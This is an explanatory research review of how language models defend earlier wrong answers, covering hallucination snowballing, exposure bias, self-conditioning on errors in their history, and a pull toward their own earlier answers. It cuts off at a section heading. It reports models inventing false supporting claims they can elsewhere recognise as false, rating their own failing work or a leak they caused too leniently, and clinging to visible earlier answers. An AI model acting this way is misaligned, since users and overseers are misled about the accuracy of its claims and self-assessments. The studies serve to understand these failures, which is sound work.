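The study used three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether they connect one city to another. The correct answer to every senator and flight question was no. A model that answered incorrectly would therefore tend to support its answer with a claim that was easy to check, such as an invented factorisation or a flight that isn't on the list.

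The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4% of ChatGPT's replies and 95.7% of GPT-4's. Average accuracy was 39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is prime, it said no and claimed that 9791 equals 13 × 751, which is actually 9763. In a new session, they asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and, separately, whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 correctly answered "No" to both.

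The researchers ran this kind of check on every wrong answer. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 identified 87% of its false supporting claims as false, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | False claim recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | False claim recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |
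| Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |

ChatGPT accepted most of its false factors in the new session too, so many of its mistakes about primes were probably just bad arithmetic. (The 67% average uses 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, although the paper's own counts give 64%.)

The low accuracy could come from a default answer of "not prime." The researchers asked only about primes, so a model that always gave that answer would be wrong every time, even though it would be right about 89% of the time on numbers picked at random between 1,000 and 20,000. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4's "No" reflected anything about 9791. If it was a default, there was no correct earlier assessment for the reply to overwrite.

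### Answering before working it out

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when a model states its answer before its reasons and the problem takes more sequential steps than the network can carry out while producing one token. The number of steps is limited because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Following a chain of flights is hard in this way because each flight depends on where the last one landed.

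The researchers cite theoretical work showing that, if standard conjectures hold, a transformer with limited numerical precision can't solve primality testing or graph connectivity in a single step. That result applies to problems above a certain size, so it doesn't prove that a problem with 12 flights is too large. It also doesn't apply to the senator questions, which mainly require recall. Still, once the reply opens with "No", a coherent continuation has to support that answer. The researchers think the underlying cause is probably exposure bias, the mismatch between training on other people's text and generating from one's own.

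If answering too early is the problem, putting the reasoning first should help. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the error rate from 83.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4 and from 60.1% to 9.4% for ChatGPT. The number of GPT-4 replies that involved snowballing fell from 1,086 to 55 out of 1,500, though Zhang and colleagues stress that those 55 made up about 95% of its remaining errors. The prompt both delayed the answer and gave the models more tokens to compute with, so the result can't show which change mattered more.

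In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added an open model, Llama-2-70B, which recognised 94% of its false claims. The step-by-step prompt had mixed results on this model. The researchers also wrote harder questions that asked about three numbers, three states or three routes at once. Even with the prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half of these wrong, and over 65% of the wrong answers snowballed. After reading the replies, the researchers concluded that the models had gone back to committing to an answer too early. Beam search, which here tracked ten candidate replies and picked the most probable, left Llama's average error rate unchanged at 66.7%.

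Vision-language models behave similarly. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that open models' performance dropped by at least 31% when their context contained an earlier generated hallucination. Using the image itself to adjust the output probabilities prevented more than 24% of the errors caused by these hallucinations.

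### What a new session leaves open

The model can judge the claim correctly in a new session, but nobody read its internal states while it was making the claim.

The two situations also pose different problems. When GPT-4 chose the token "13", it was completing a phrase like "It can be factored into", which has no true completion for a prime number, and the text did not yet contain a 13 to test. In the new session, the prompt contained both numbers, and GPT-4 only had to judge whether one divides the other. It may never have made that comparison the first time. Alternatively, its hidden states may have represented the mismatch just after it wrote "13 × 751", without affecting what came next. Only in the second case would the model have failed to act on an internal assessment. A probe on the hidden states at "751" could help distinguish the two cases.

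The divisibility checks are also a little too easy to pass, because the correct answer was always "No". Only one number in 13 is divisible by 13, so "No" is a good guess without any arithmetic. A better test would include some true factors. ChatGPT's 37% shows that it, at least, didn't always answer "No".

### Why entropy falls after the first false token

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, looked at the probabilities behind the words. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with the hallucinated stretches marked token by token, and recomputed the logits for responses from Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. From the logits they calculated several measures of uncertainty, including entropy:

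$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated stretch from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, though this varied a lot between responses. None of the measures did much better than guessing on the later tokens of the same stretch.

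It is tempting to picture a model that hesitates, commits and then convinces itself. But entropy would fall in this way even if the model's assessment of the claim never changed. Suppose a model is about to invent a senator, and four names with different first names are equally likely. The entropy at the first name is 2 bits. The model picks "Willis", after which "Smith" has a probability of 0.98 and one other surname has 0.02, so the entropy is 0.14 bits. In general,

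$$H(\text{full name}) = H(\text{first name}) + H(\text{surname} \mid \text{first name}),$$

and here nearly all of the uncertainty is in the first term. The model has no more evidence for Willis Smith than it had before. Picking a token settled which name to write, and the surname mostly follows from the first name, as it would for a real senator. Next-token entropy measures uncertainty about the wording given everything written so far, including the mistake. It can be low while the hidden states still contain signs that the claim is false, and Snel and Oh leave hidden states to future work.

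Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found the same pattern in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. Entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim and halved within one token. When a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, scored the same text, its disagreement with the model that wrote it took three to five tokens to halve. The unsupported claim could therefore be detected for slightly longer with a second model than from the first model's entropy.

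Chakrabarti also found that false claims cluster. In the smallest model, a claim had a 74% chance of being unsupported after a supported claim and about an 80% chance after an unsupported one. At 8 billion parameters, the figures were 29% and about 50%. An unsupported claim therefore multiplied the risk for the next one by about 1.7 in the larger model, compared with 1.1 in the smallest. The effect also appeared within responses that contained both true and false claims, which partly controls for difficult topics. However, a model that can accurately describe someone's childhood but not their career would still produce clusters, even if its earlier false claims didn't cause later ones. Chakrabarti reduced later false claims by 35–74% by using a stronger model's probabilities to adjust next-token probabilities at risky points, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

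### The same error in the model's turn and the user's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used a more controlled comparison. Instead of waiting for a model to make a mistake, Tsui planted the same mistake in one of two places. The model might find "The answer is 3" already written in its own turn after a question about 1 + 1, or it might find the question and the wrong answer together in the user's message. Tsui then measured how often the model arrived at the right answer, and defined the blind spot as

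$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}.$$

On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.7% when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in its own, a relative drop, or blind spot, of 57.2%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, tested on problems ranging from trivial sums to competition-style maths.

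Lack of knowledge can't explain a gap like that on 1 + 1, but the two conditions differ in more than who seems to have made the mistake. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas the model's own turn can end after a complete sentence. In Tsui's illustration, the model stops right after "The answer is 3". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. Tsui also found an internal direction linked to that role that partly controls the effect.

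Because planted errors aren't really the model's own either, Tsui collected mistakes that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made themselves, and presented them to the models as the user's text. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases, far below the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues reported for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those two models are larger, but Tsui's task was also much harder. Tsui's models had to find the error in a whole solution and fix it, while Zhang and colleagues picked out the false claim and asked about it directly.

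In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate work instead of continuing it. GPT-5 wrote patches for software bugs and scored how likely each was to be correct. When a patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, the scores had an AUROC of 0.99 for distinguishing patches that passed the tests from those that failed. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated a patch in the same turn as writing it, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch in the next turn, mainly because it scored failing patches too highly. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

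The bias can be extreme in individual cases. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Merely telling a model that it had written a patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) did find that such labels shifted scores when models judged proposals, but not always in favour of work labelled as the model's own. The direction depended on the criterion and reversed for feasibility.

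### Reasoning models

Reasoning models reason at length before they answer, which should keep them from committing to an answer early. On Tsui's test, their blind spot is small or even negative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 91.6% of grade-school maths problems when the error was in its own turn and 88.9% when it was in the user's. Tsui attributes this to training data. In ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contains no "Wait", "But", "However" or similar marker of a correction. In two of the datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 markers. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

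However, reasoning models can still make factual errors while working through a problem that they avoid when asked about the fact directly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of them a reasoning model. For each wrong answer, a much larger model found the faulty step and, if it contained a factual error, turned it into a standalone question. The small model answered nearly 70% of these questions correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute the original errors to interference from the surrounding reasoning. Some may instead have been chance errors in sampling, and a well-phrased question may be easier than the original step. The faulty steps also weren't necessarily attempts to defend an earlier answer.

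Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on reasoning and found no consistent change in its bias when judging its own work. The newest models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so current models may do better or worse. Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models hallucinate more overall, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that lists repeated flawed steps and answers that contradict the reasoning among these models' typical failures.

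In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found a question on which reasoning barely helps. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The only sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 85–100% of sampled replies under each of five system prompts, with or without reasoning. Reasoning appeared to help in an initial run, but many replies in that run hit a 1,024-token limit before giving an answer.

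Jo then looked for the answer in the hidden states, using a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Just before the recommendation appeared, this tool answered "walk" for 15 of 22 replies (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. The test was very narrow, covering one model, one question and one layer. The readings showed no significant trend between the start of the reply and the recommendation, and they were sensitive to how Jo phrased the question. On 16 replies where the text being read already included the recommendation to walk, the tool answered "walk" twice when Jo asked an open question and 11 times when the question named both options.

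The tool also reported "walk" for five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. It may have detected only an association between a distance of 100 metres and walking, rather than an answer the model had committed to. If it did detect an early answer, the model started with the wrong answer in those five replies and replaced it with the right one as it wrote.

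## Errors that build up when a model continues its own text

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" suggests that exposure bias may be the underlying cause of hallucination snowballing. If so, a model's own words can cause it to make errors even when its first assessment of the question is still intact, and errors should accumulate as a response gets longer.

### Where the idea comes from

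In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of a human-written text from the words before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. If the model gets the fifth word wrong, its prediction of the sixth is unaffected, because the training software supplies the correct fifth word. When the model generates text, it continues from its own words, including any wrong ones. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) argued in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake can put the model in a state it never encountered in training, where further mistakes are likely.

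Their remedy was to flip a weighted coin before each training word to decide whether to feed in the true previous word or the model's own guess. They increased the share of guesses as training went on. On image captions, this raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random words instead of the model's guesses gave a score of 29.2, so some of the gain came from noise alone. A model trained only on its own guesses scored 11.2.

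In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named exposure bias and pointed out a flaw in the coin-flip method. Suppose the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The next training target is still the fifth word of the human sentence, "walk", so the method teaches the model to write "I took a walk walk". Ranzato and colleagues instead let the model write part or all of a sentence, scored the result, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring sentences more likely.

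### Cost that grows with the square of the length

The mathematics came from work on programs that learn to play video games by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such a program's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the program disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert gets into, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the program's total cost $J(\pi)$ and the expert's total cost $J(\pi^*)$ then satisfy

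$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound has one factor of $T$ because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, so its probability is at most $T\epsilon$. It has a second because the program may then face an unfamiliar situation and get every remaining step wrong. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows 100 extra mistakes, so every step could be wrong. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of extra mistakes would be at most 1.

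The bound is a worst case, but mistakes do grow quadratically in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for the expected number of mistakes in one such sequence-prediction task. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 29 mistakes. It fits a process in which one slip makes every later step wrong until a second slip happens to undo it.

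### Adding a chance of recovery

A simpler version of the argument is common in discussions of language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents it with assumptions similar to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun: every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of completing $t$ steps without an error is then $p^t$. With a 1% error rate per step, $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so about 37% of 100-step outputs and almost no 1,000-step outputs would be error-free.

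Now suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability $a = 0.01$ at each step, and a model on the wrong track recovers with probability $r = 0.2$. The share of outputs in error, $e$, stops changing when as many go wrong as recover:

$$(1-e)\,a = e\,r, \qquad e = \frac{a}{a+r} = \frac{0.01}{0.21} \approx 4.8\%.$$

| Chance of recovery per step | In error at step 10 | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
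|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In every row, the error rate is 1% and 37% of the outputs get through 100 steps without a mistake. In the bottom row, however, most of the other 63% have recovered from their mistakes by step 100. The pessimistic result therefore depends on the assumption that errors are permanent, which is more reasonable for some tasks than others. A single false step can invalidate a proof, but a model that corrects an arithmetic mistake can still reach the right answer.

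The calculation also assumes that the two probabilities stay constant. If each error makes the next one more likely or recovery less likely, the share in error will be higher than 4.8%. Only measurements can show how far a real model departs from these figures.

### Two tests that seem to disagree

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue openings written either by people or by the model itself. If exposure bias is serious, the model should do much better with the human openings, and the gap should grow as the openings get longer.

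The advantage of human-written openings was about 1% or less on standard measures of word overlap and variety, and it did not clearly grow as the openings went from 20 to 60 words. On a scale of 0 to 5, human raters gave the continuations of 60-word openings 3.61 for quality when a person had written the opening and 3.59 when the model had. The gap was a little larger for consistency with the opening (3.93 against 3.80), though it is also harder to be consistent with a poor opening.

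He and colleagues then shuffled the words of the human-written openings. This made the continuations 6–10% worse in word overlap, but the gap shrank as the model kept writing, which they call self-recovery. The continuations mainly regained their resemblance to ordinary Wikipedia prose, and a model can return to fluent prose while describing a battle that never happened. They acknowledge that a model that ignored all previous words would easily pass their test.

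Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They had the smallest GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a total of 512 tokens each. They used a GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia as a stand-in for an ideal writer, and measured how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed on human text and on text the first model had generated. The accumulated difference on generated text grew almost with the square of the length. Under greedy decoding, the total was 61% higher than it would have been if the first model had done as well on its own text as on human text.

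Arora and colleagues measured a total 61% above the no-accumulation figure, while the quadratic bound would allow a total several hundred times that figure at these lengths. The excess depended heavily on the decoding rule, and was 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% with a setting that makes unlikely words more probable. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 got stuck repeating that "the blockade was broken on 23 December", but with sampling it usually avoided such loops. One weakness of the method is that the stand-in also learned from human text, so it may evaluate strange text poorly.

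The two results conflict less than they seem to. Arora and colleagues added up differences in probability over hundreds of tokens, while He and colleagues scored the next 20 words after a fairly short opening. Small models can write nearly as well after their own words as after someone else's and still drift over a long passage, especially if they always pick the most likely word. Neither experiment tested whether the models retained any assessment.

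### Mistakes planted in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues tested larger models on a task with one right answer at every step. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is "doubt", worth −64, the right reply is −7. The researchers counted a reply as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake did not make every later reply count as wrong.

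All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. To test whether length alone caused this decline, the researchers replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

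Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so length alone was not much of a problem for them. But their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

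They suggest a link with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A history full of wrong totals acts as a set of examples of getting the task wrong. Consistent with this, when they removed the step-by-step reasoning from earlier turns, models stopped reasoning step by step, even though the prompt still told them to.

If the bad examples are the problem, removing them should help. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context did improve Gemma 3 12B's performance, although this works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns. Telling models to recheck their previous total had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while rechecking.

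The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning ("thinking mode") in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed stable even if every earlier reply was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models favor correct answers over likely continuations, or that removing the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation may help. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since the same models showed the effect with thinking switched off, though it may have mostly shaped how they behave in thinking mode.

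The researchers also read the reasoning and found no references to earlier totals. The words from earlier turns were still in the conversation, so a model could work out the total without relying on any previous reply.

Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic tasks because, as Sinha and colleagues note, it is often a matter of opinion whether a step was correct. They reviewed annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning.

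### Training on the model's own samples

Exposure bias was originally a claim about models trained only on text they had not generated. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. During this training, the model continues text it generated itself, including any mistakes. A response that corrects a mistake can score higher than one that continues from it, so the model may learn to recover from errors.

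Theory gives some support to this approach. Ross and colleagues prove that if $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations the program itself gets into, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always repair the damage at a cost of 3, the bound for 100 steps and a 1% error rate drops from 100 to 3. If a mistake can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows quadratically with $T$. Training on one's own samples therefore helps most when mistakes are recoverable.

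Their algorithm needs an expert to provide the right action in each situation the program reaches. Reinforcement learning on language models often provides only a score for the finished response, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly. The training also doesn't cover every situation. A model that has learned to fix slips in its own algebra may never have encountered a conversation with 100 wrong totals. Reinforcement learning does give a model experience of its own text, but the model may still do worse after its own mistakes for other reasons, such as copying patterns in the context.

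### When a wrong answer becomes fixed

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a written solution after which a failing model can no longer recover. They computed the entropy of each next-token distribution and four related measures of uncertainty, then took the mean and maximum of each over the first 128, 256, 400 and so on up to 2,048 tokens. They used these values in a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. They scored the classifier with PR-AUC, which is similar to AUROC but depends more on what share of the flagged solutions are failures.

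Thoria and colleagues did this for 23 combinations of a model and a set of problems. In 14 of them, including Gemma 4 31B on coding problems, some early part of the solution predicted failure better than the whole solution did. They call these committed failures, and they call the length at which prediction was best the commitment point. In the other nine, which they call persistent uncertainty, the full solution was generally the best predictor, as with Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths.

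The evidence for a commitment point is weaker than those counts suggest. All 14 committed cases show an advantage for the early part, but the researchers used that advantage to identify them. They also picked the best of several lengths for each combination, which tends to inflate the difference. Even so, the pooled advantage was only 0.013 in PR-AUC. A commitment point also describes a whole set of solutions, so it doesn't show when any particular solution became impossible to rescue. Uncertainty may be less informative later simply because most of the wording follows from the method the model has already chosen.

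A more direct test is to cut a solution off and have the model finish it again. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, did this with five reasoning models on four sets of hard maths and science problems. They kept the first 75% of each solution and checked whether the model's new ending reached the same answer. They included only problems that the model had got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

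Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. With GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad-level science problems, 66.0% of correct answers came back, compared with 22.3% of wrong ones. The smallest gap was 45.0% against 37.5%, and the largest was 75.6% against 15.3%. Iwase and colleagues use this prefix consistency to weight votes among many solutions to the same problem. In the median case, the weighted vote needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than an ordinary majority vote to reach nearly the same accuracy.

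In 17 of the 20 combinations, fewer than half of the wrong answers recurred when the model continued from three quarters of the way through the solution, so the answer was usually not yet settled at that point. The new answer could still be wrong in a different way, and in some solutions the mistake may have come in the part that the researchers cut, so this result doesn't show that the model usually recovered. The researchers also left out problems that the model always got wrong, where it may be most likely to repeat a wrong answer.

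Some of the gap would appear even if the prefix had no influence, so the gap alone does not show that the model registers which of its solutions are sound. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. If it solves the problem twice from scratch, the second attempt repeats a right first answer 40% of the time but a wrong one only 20% of the time, because the wrong attempts are split among three answers. A comparison with fresh attempts at the same problems would show how much the prefix adds.

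### Why worse output doesn't show a lost assessment

A model can do worse after its own errors without having lost any information. The errors may have made the problem harder, or the model may be copying them as examples. It may also never have had a correct assessment to lose. In the running-total experiment, the researchers wrote the wrong totals themselves, so the model had no earlier judgement of those sums for its own words to overwrite. The conversation still contained everything needed to work out the right total, and with thinking switched on, Qwen3 maintained its accuracy despite the same kind of errors in its history.

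A model's recovery from an error also doesn't show that it kept its first assessment, since it may have worked out the answer again from the prompt. Telling these two possibilities apart would require looking at the hidden states, which none of these experiments on accumulating errors did.

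## How one answer pulls the next

A model can give the same wrong answer twice without the first answer influencing the second. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), models answered questions directly and then solved the same questions with full reasoning. The reasoning often ended in the same wrong answer, but a single gap in the model's knowledge could produce both answers. To isolate self-commitment, the influence of a model's earlier answer on its later ones, researchers have to change or hide the first answer and keep the rest of the conversation the same.

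### Showing or hiding the first answer

In the Google DeepMind study *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B answer 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then asked every question again. In some versions the model could see its first answer in the conversation, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". The second prompt also included advice attributed to another language model and gave that model's accuracy, from 50% (guessing) to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or offer no answer.

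| How often Gemma changed its answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| No advice | about 12% | 0% |
| Invented cities, with latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

(The 12% follows from the other averages, since Gemma almost never abandoned an answer that the adviser supported.)

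Without advice, the second prompt contained no new evidence about the city. Gemma still changed about 12% of its answers when the prompt hid them, because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt, but it changed none when the prompt showed them. Across all kinds of advice, showing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it, as measured from the logits, by about 21 percentage points.

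To check whether Gemma was simply copying the visible answer without processing the question, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it gets right essentially every time, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown, so it was clearly still using the question. It kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although some of those prompts included advice that recommended it.

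The pull disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to a different model of similar size. This counts against another possible explanation, that Gemma treats a visible answer as evidence. Another model's answer should be at least as good evidence as Gemma's own, because the other model might know something Gemma doesn't.

This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that telling a model it had written a patch barely changed its rating. But they told the model it had written text in a user's message, whereas the other study told the model it had not written an earlier answer. A label may be able to cancel the effect of an answer's place in the conversation but unable to create it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) shows that place matters. Six open models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a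 user, and presenting a model's answer as the user's text reduced the model's overconfidence.

The same experiment also found a bias in the other direction. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks option a. By Bayes' rule, the probability of b should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

so b is still the better choice. With its first answer hidden, however, Gemma switched more than half the time in such cases unless its initial confidence was above 96%. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose opinion is worthless, usually got it to switch if its confidence was below 77%. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would.

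Self-commitment can therefore offset an excessive loss of confidence under opposing advice. When Gemma received such advice, its final confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low if that answer was hidden, but only about 9 points too high if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their first answer more often when it was visible.

The confidence figures come from logits, and a model's stated confidence may measure something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, while log-probabilities track whether the answer is correct.

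### Two conversations that differ in one token

Hiding an answer shows that it has an effect, but not how the effect travels through the network. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) traced the effect's path in 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions, and three were base models without that training.

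The questions covered 120 entities: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups. Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each group, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Pairing every question with each of the other five, in both orders, gives 30 pairs per entity and 3,600 in total. In the main version, the system prompt (the text before the conversation) instructed the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey.

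Each conversation contained the first question, a "Yes" or "No" that Armstrong placed in the model's turn, and the second question. The "Yes" and "No" versions differed in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that token. Armstrong measured the second answer in log-odds,

$$\ell = \ln \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})},$$

and defined the coupling between the two questions as

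$$\kappa = \ell(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first} = \text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first} = \text{No}).$$

In an invented example using the two chess questions, the log-odds of calling chess mainly a hobby are −1.0 after "Yes, a sport" and 0.5 after "No". The coupling is −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5. Converting the log-odds $\ell$ to a probability with $P(\text{Yes}) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ gives 27% after "Yes" and 62% after "No", so the earlier answer changes which answer to the hobby question is more likely.

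The same coupling can also barely change the probability. If the log-odds were 6.5 and 8.0, the probabilities would be 99.85% and 99.97%, and the model would answer "Yes" either way. In about two thirds of the test pairs, the instruction-tuned models answered the second question with at least 99% confidence when asked it alone. This helps explain why the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" by an average of only 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models. The average for the other model, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, was 71 points.

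A negative coupling is reasonable for the chess questions, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. Most couplings were negative in 15 of the 22 models, so self-commitment in this experiment is usually not a habit of repeating "Yes".

### The direction that carries the answer forward

Armstrong then looked at the hidden state at the answer token. For each question $q$, the commitment direction is the difference that the forced answer makes there:

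$$d_q = h(\text{Yes}; q) - h(\text{No}; q).$$

Each question's direction comes from that question alone, before the second question appears. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive the coupling between them tended to be. On entities that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models. It fell to between 0.27 and 0.68 after adjusting for how similar the questions' wording was and how similar the model's states were before the answer. The correlation was generally higher in larger models and mostly close to zero in networks with random weights.

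Armstrong then averaged the directions into one shared direction per model and ablated it across a band of layers by replacing every hidden state's component along it with the typical value for ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, even when Armstrong analysed confident and unconfident answers separately. Ablating a random direction instead left at least 75%.

A shared direction across questions is expected, because "Yes" and "No" are different words and the states at those words should differ in similar ways whatever the question was. The ablation is more informative. When Armstrong split the commitment direction into a shared part and a remainder specific to the question, the remainder accounted for no more than 16% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models. This suggests that later answers depend mostly on something general, close to "the previous answer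 was yes", and very little on a specific conclusion, such as that chess is a sport.

An ablation can also reduce an effect by damaging the model in general. The first version of this ablation seriously damaged a few models. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, rose to 15 times its normal value. Nearly all of the damage came from altering the first token of the text, where many models concentrate their attention. When the ablation skipped that token, perplexity rose by 10% in Gemma-2-27B and by at most 1.3% in the other 18 instruction-tuned models. The ablation still removed at least 86% of the coupling, so general damage doesn't explain the reduction.

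Ablating the direction also changed how some models answered a single question with no previous answer in the conversation, even when the ablation skipped the first token. Sixteen of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% of their answers, but Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60% and Qwen3-4B kept 66%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no.

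The ablation worked best when applied across many layers and positions. Removing the direction only at the answer token, in a single middle layer, left 16–88% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models. By that layer, attention had already copied some of the information to later positions, so editing the answer token did not remove those copies.

### Different models read the same direction differently

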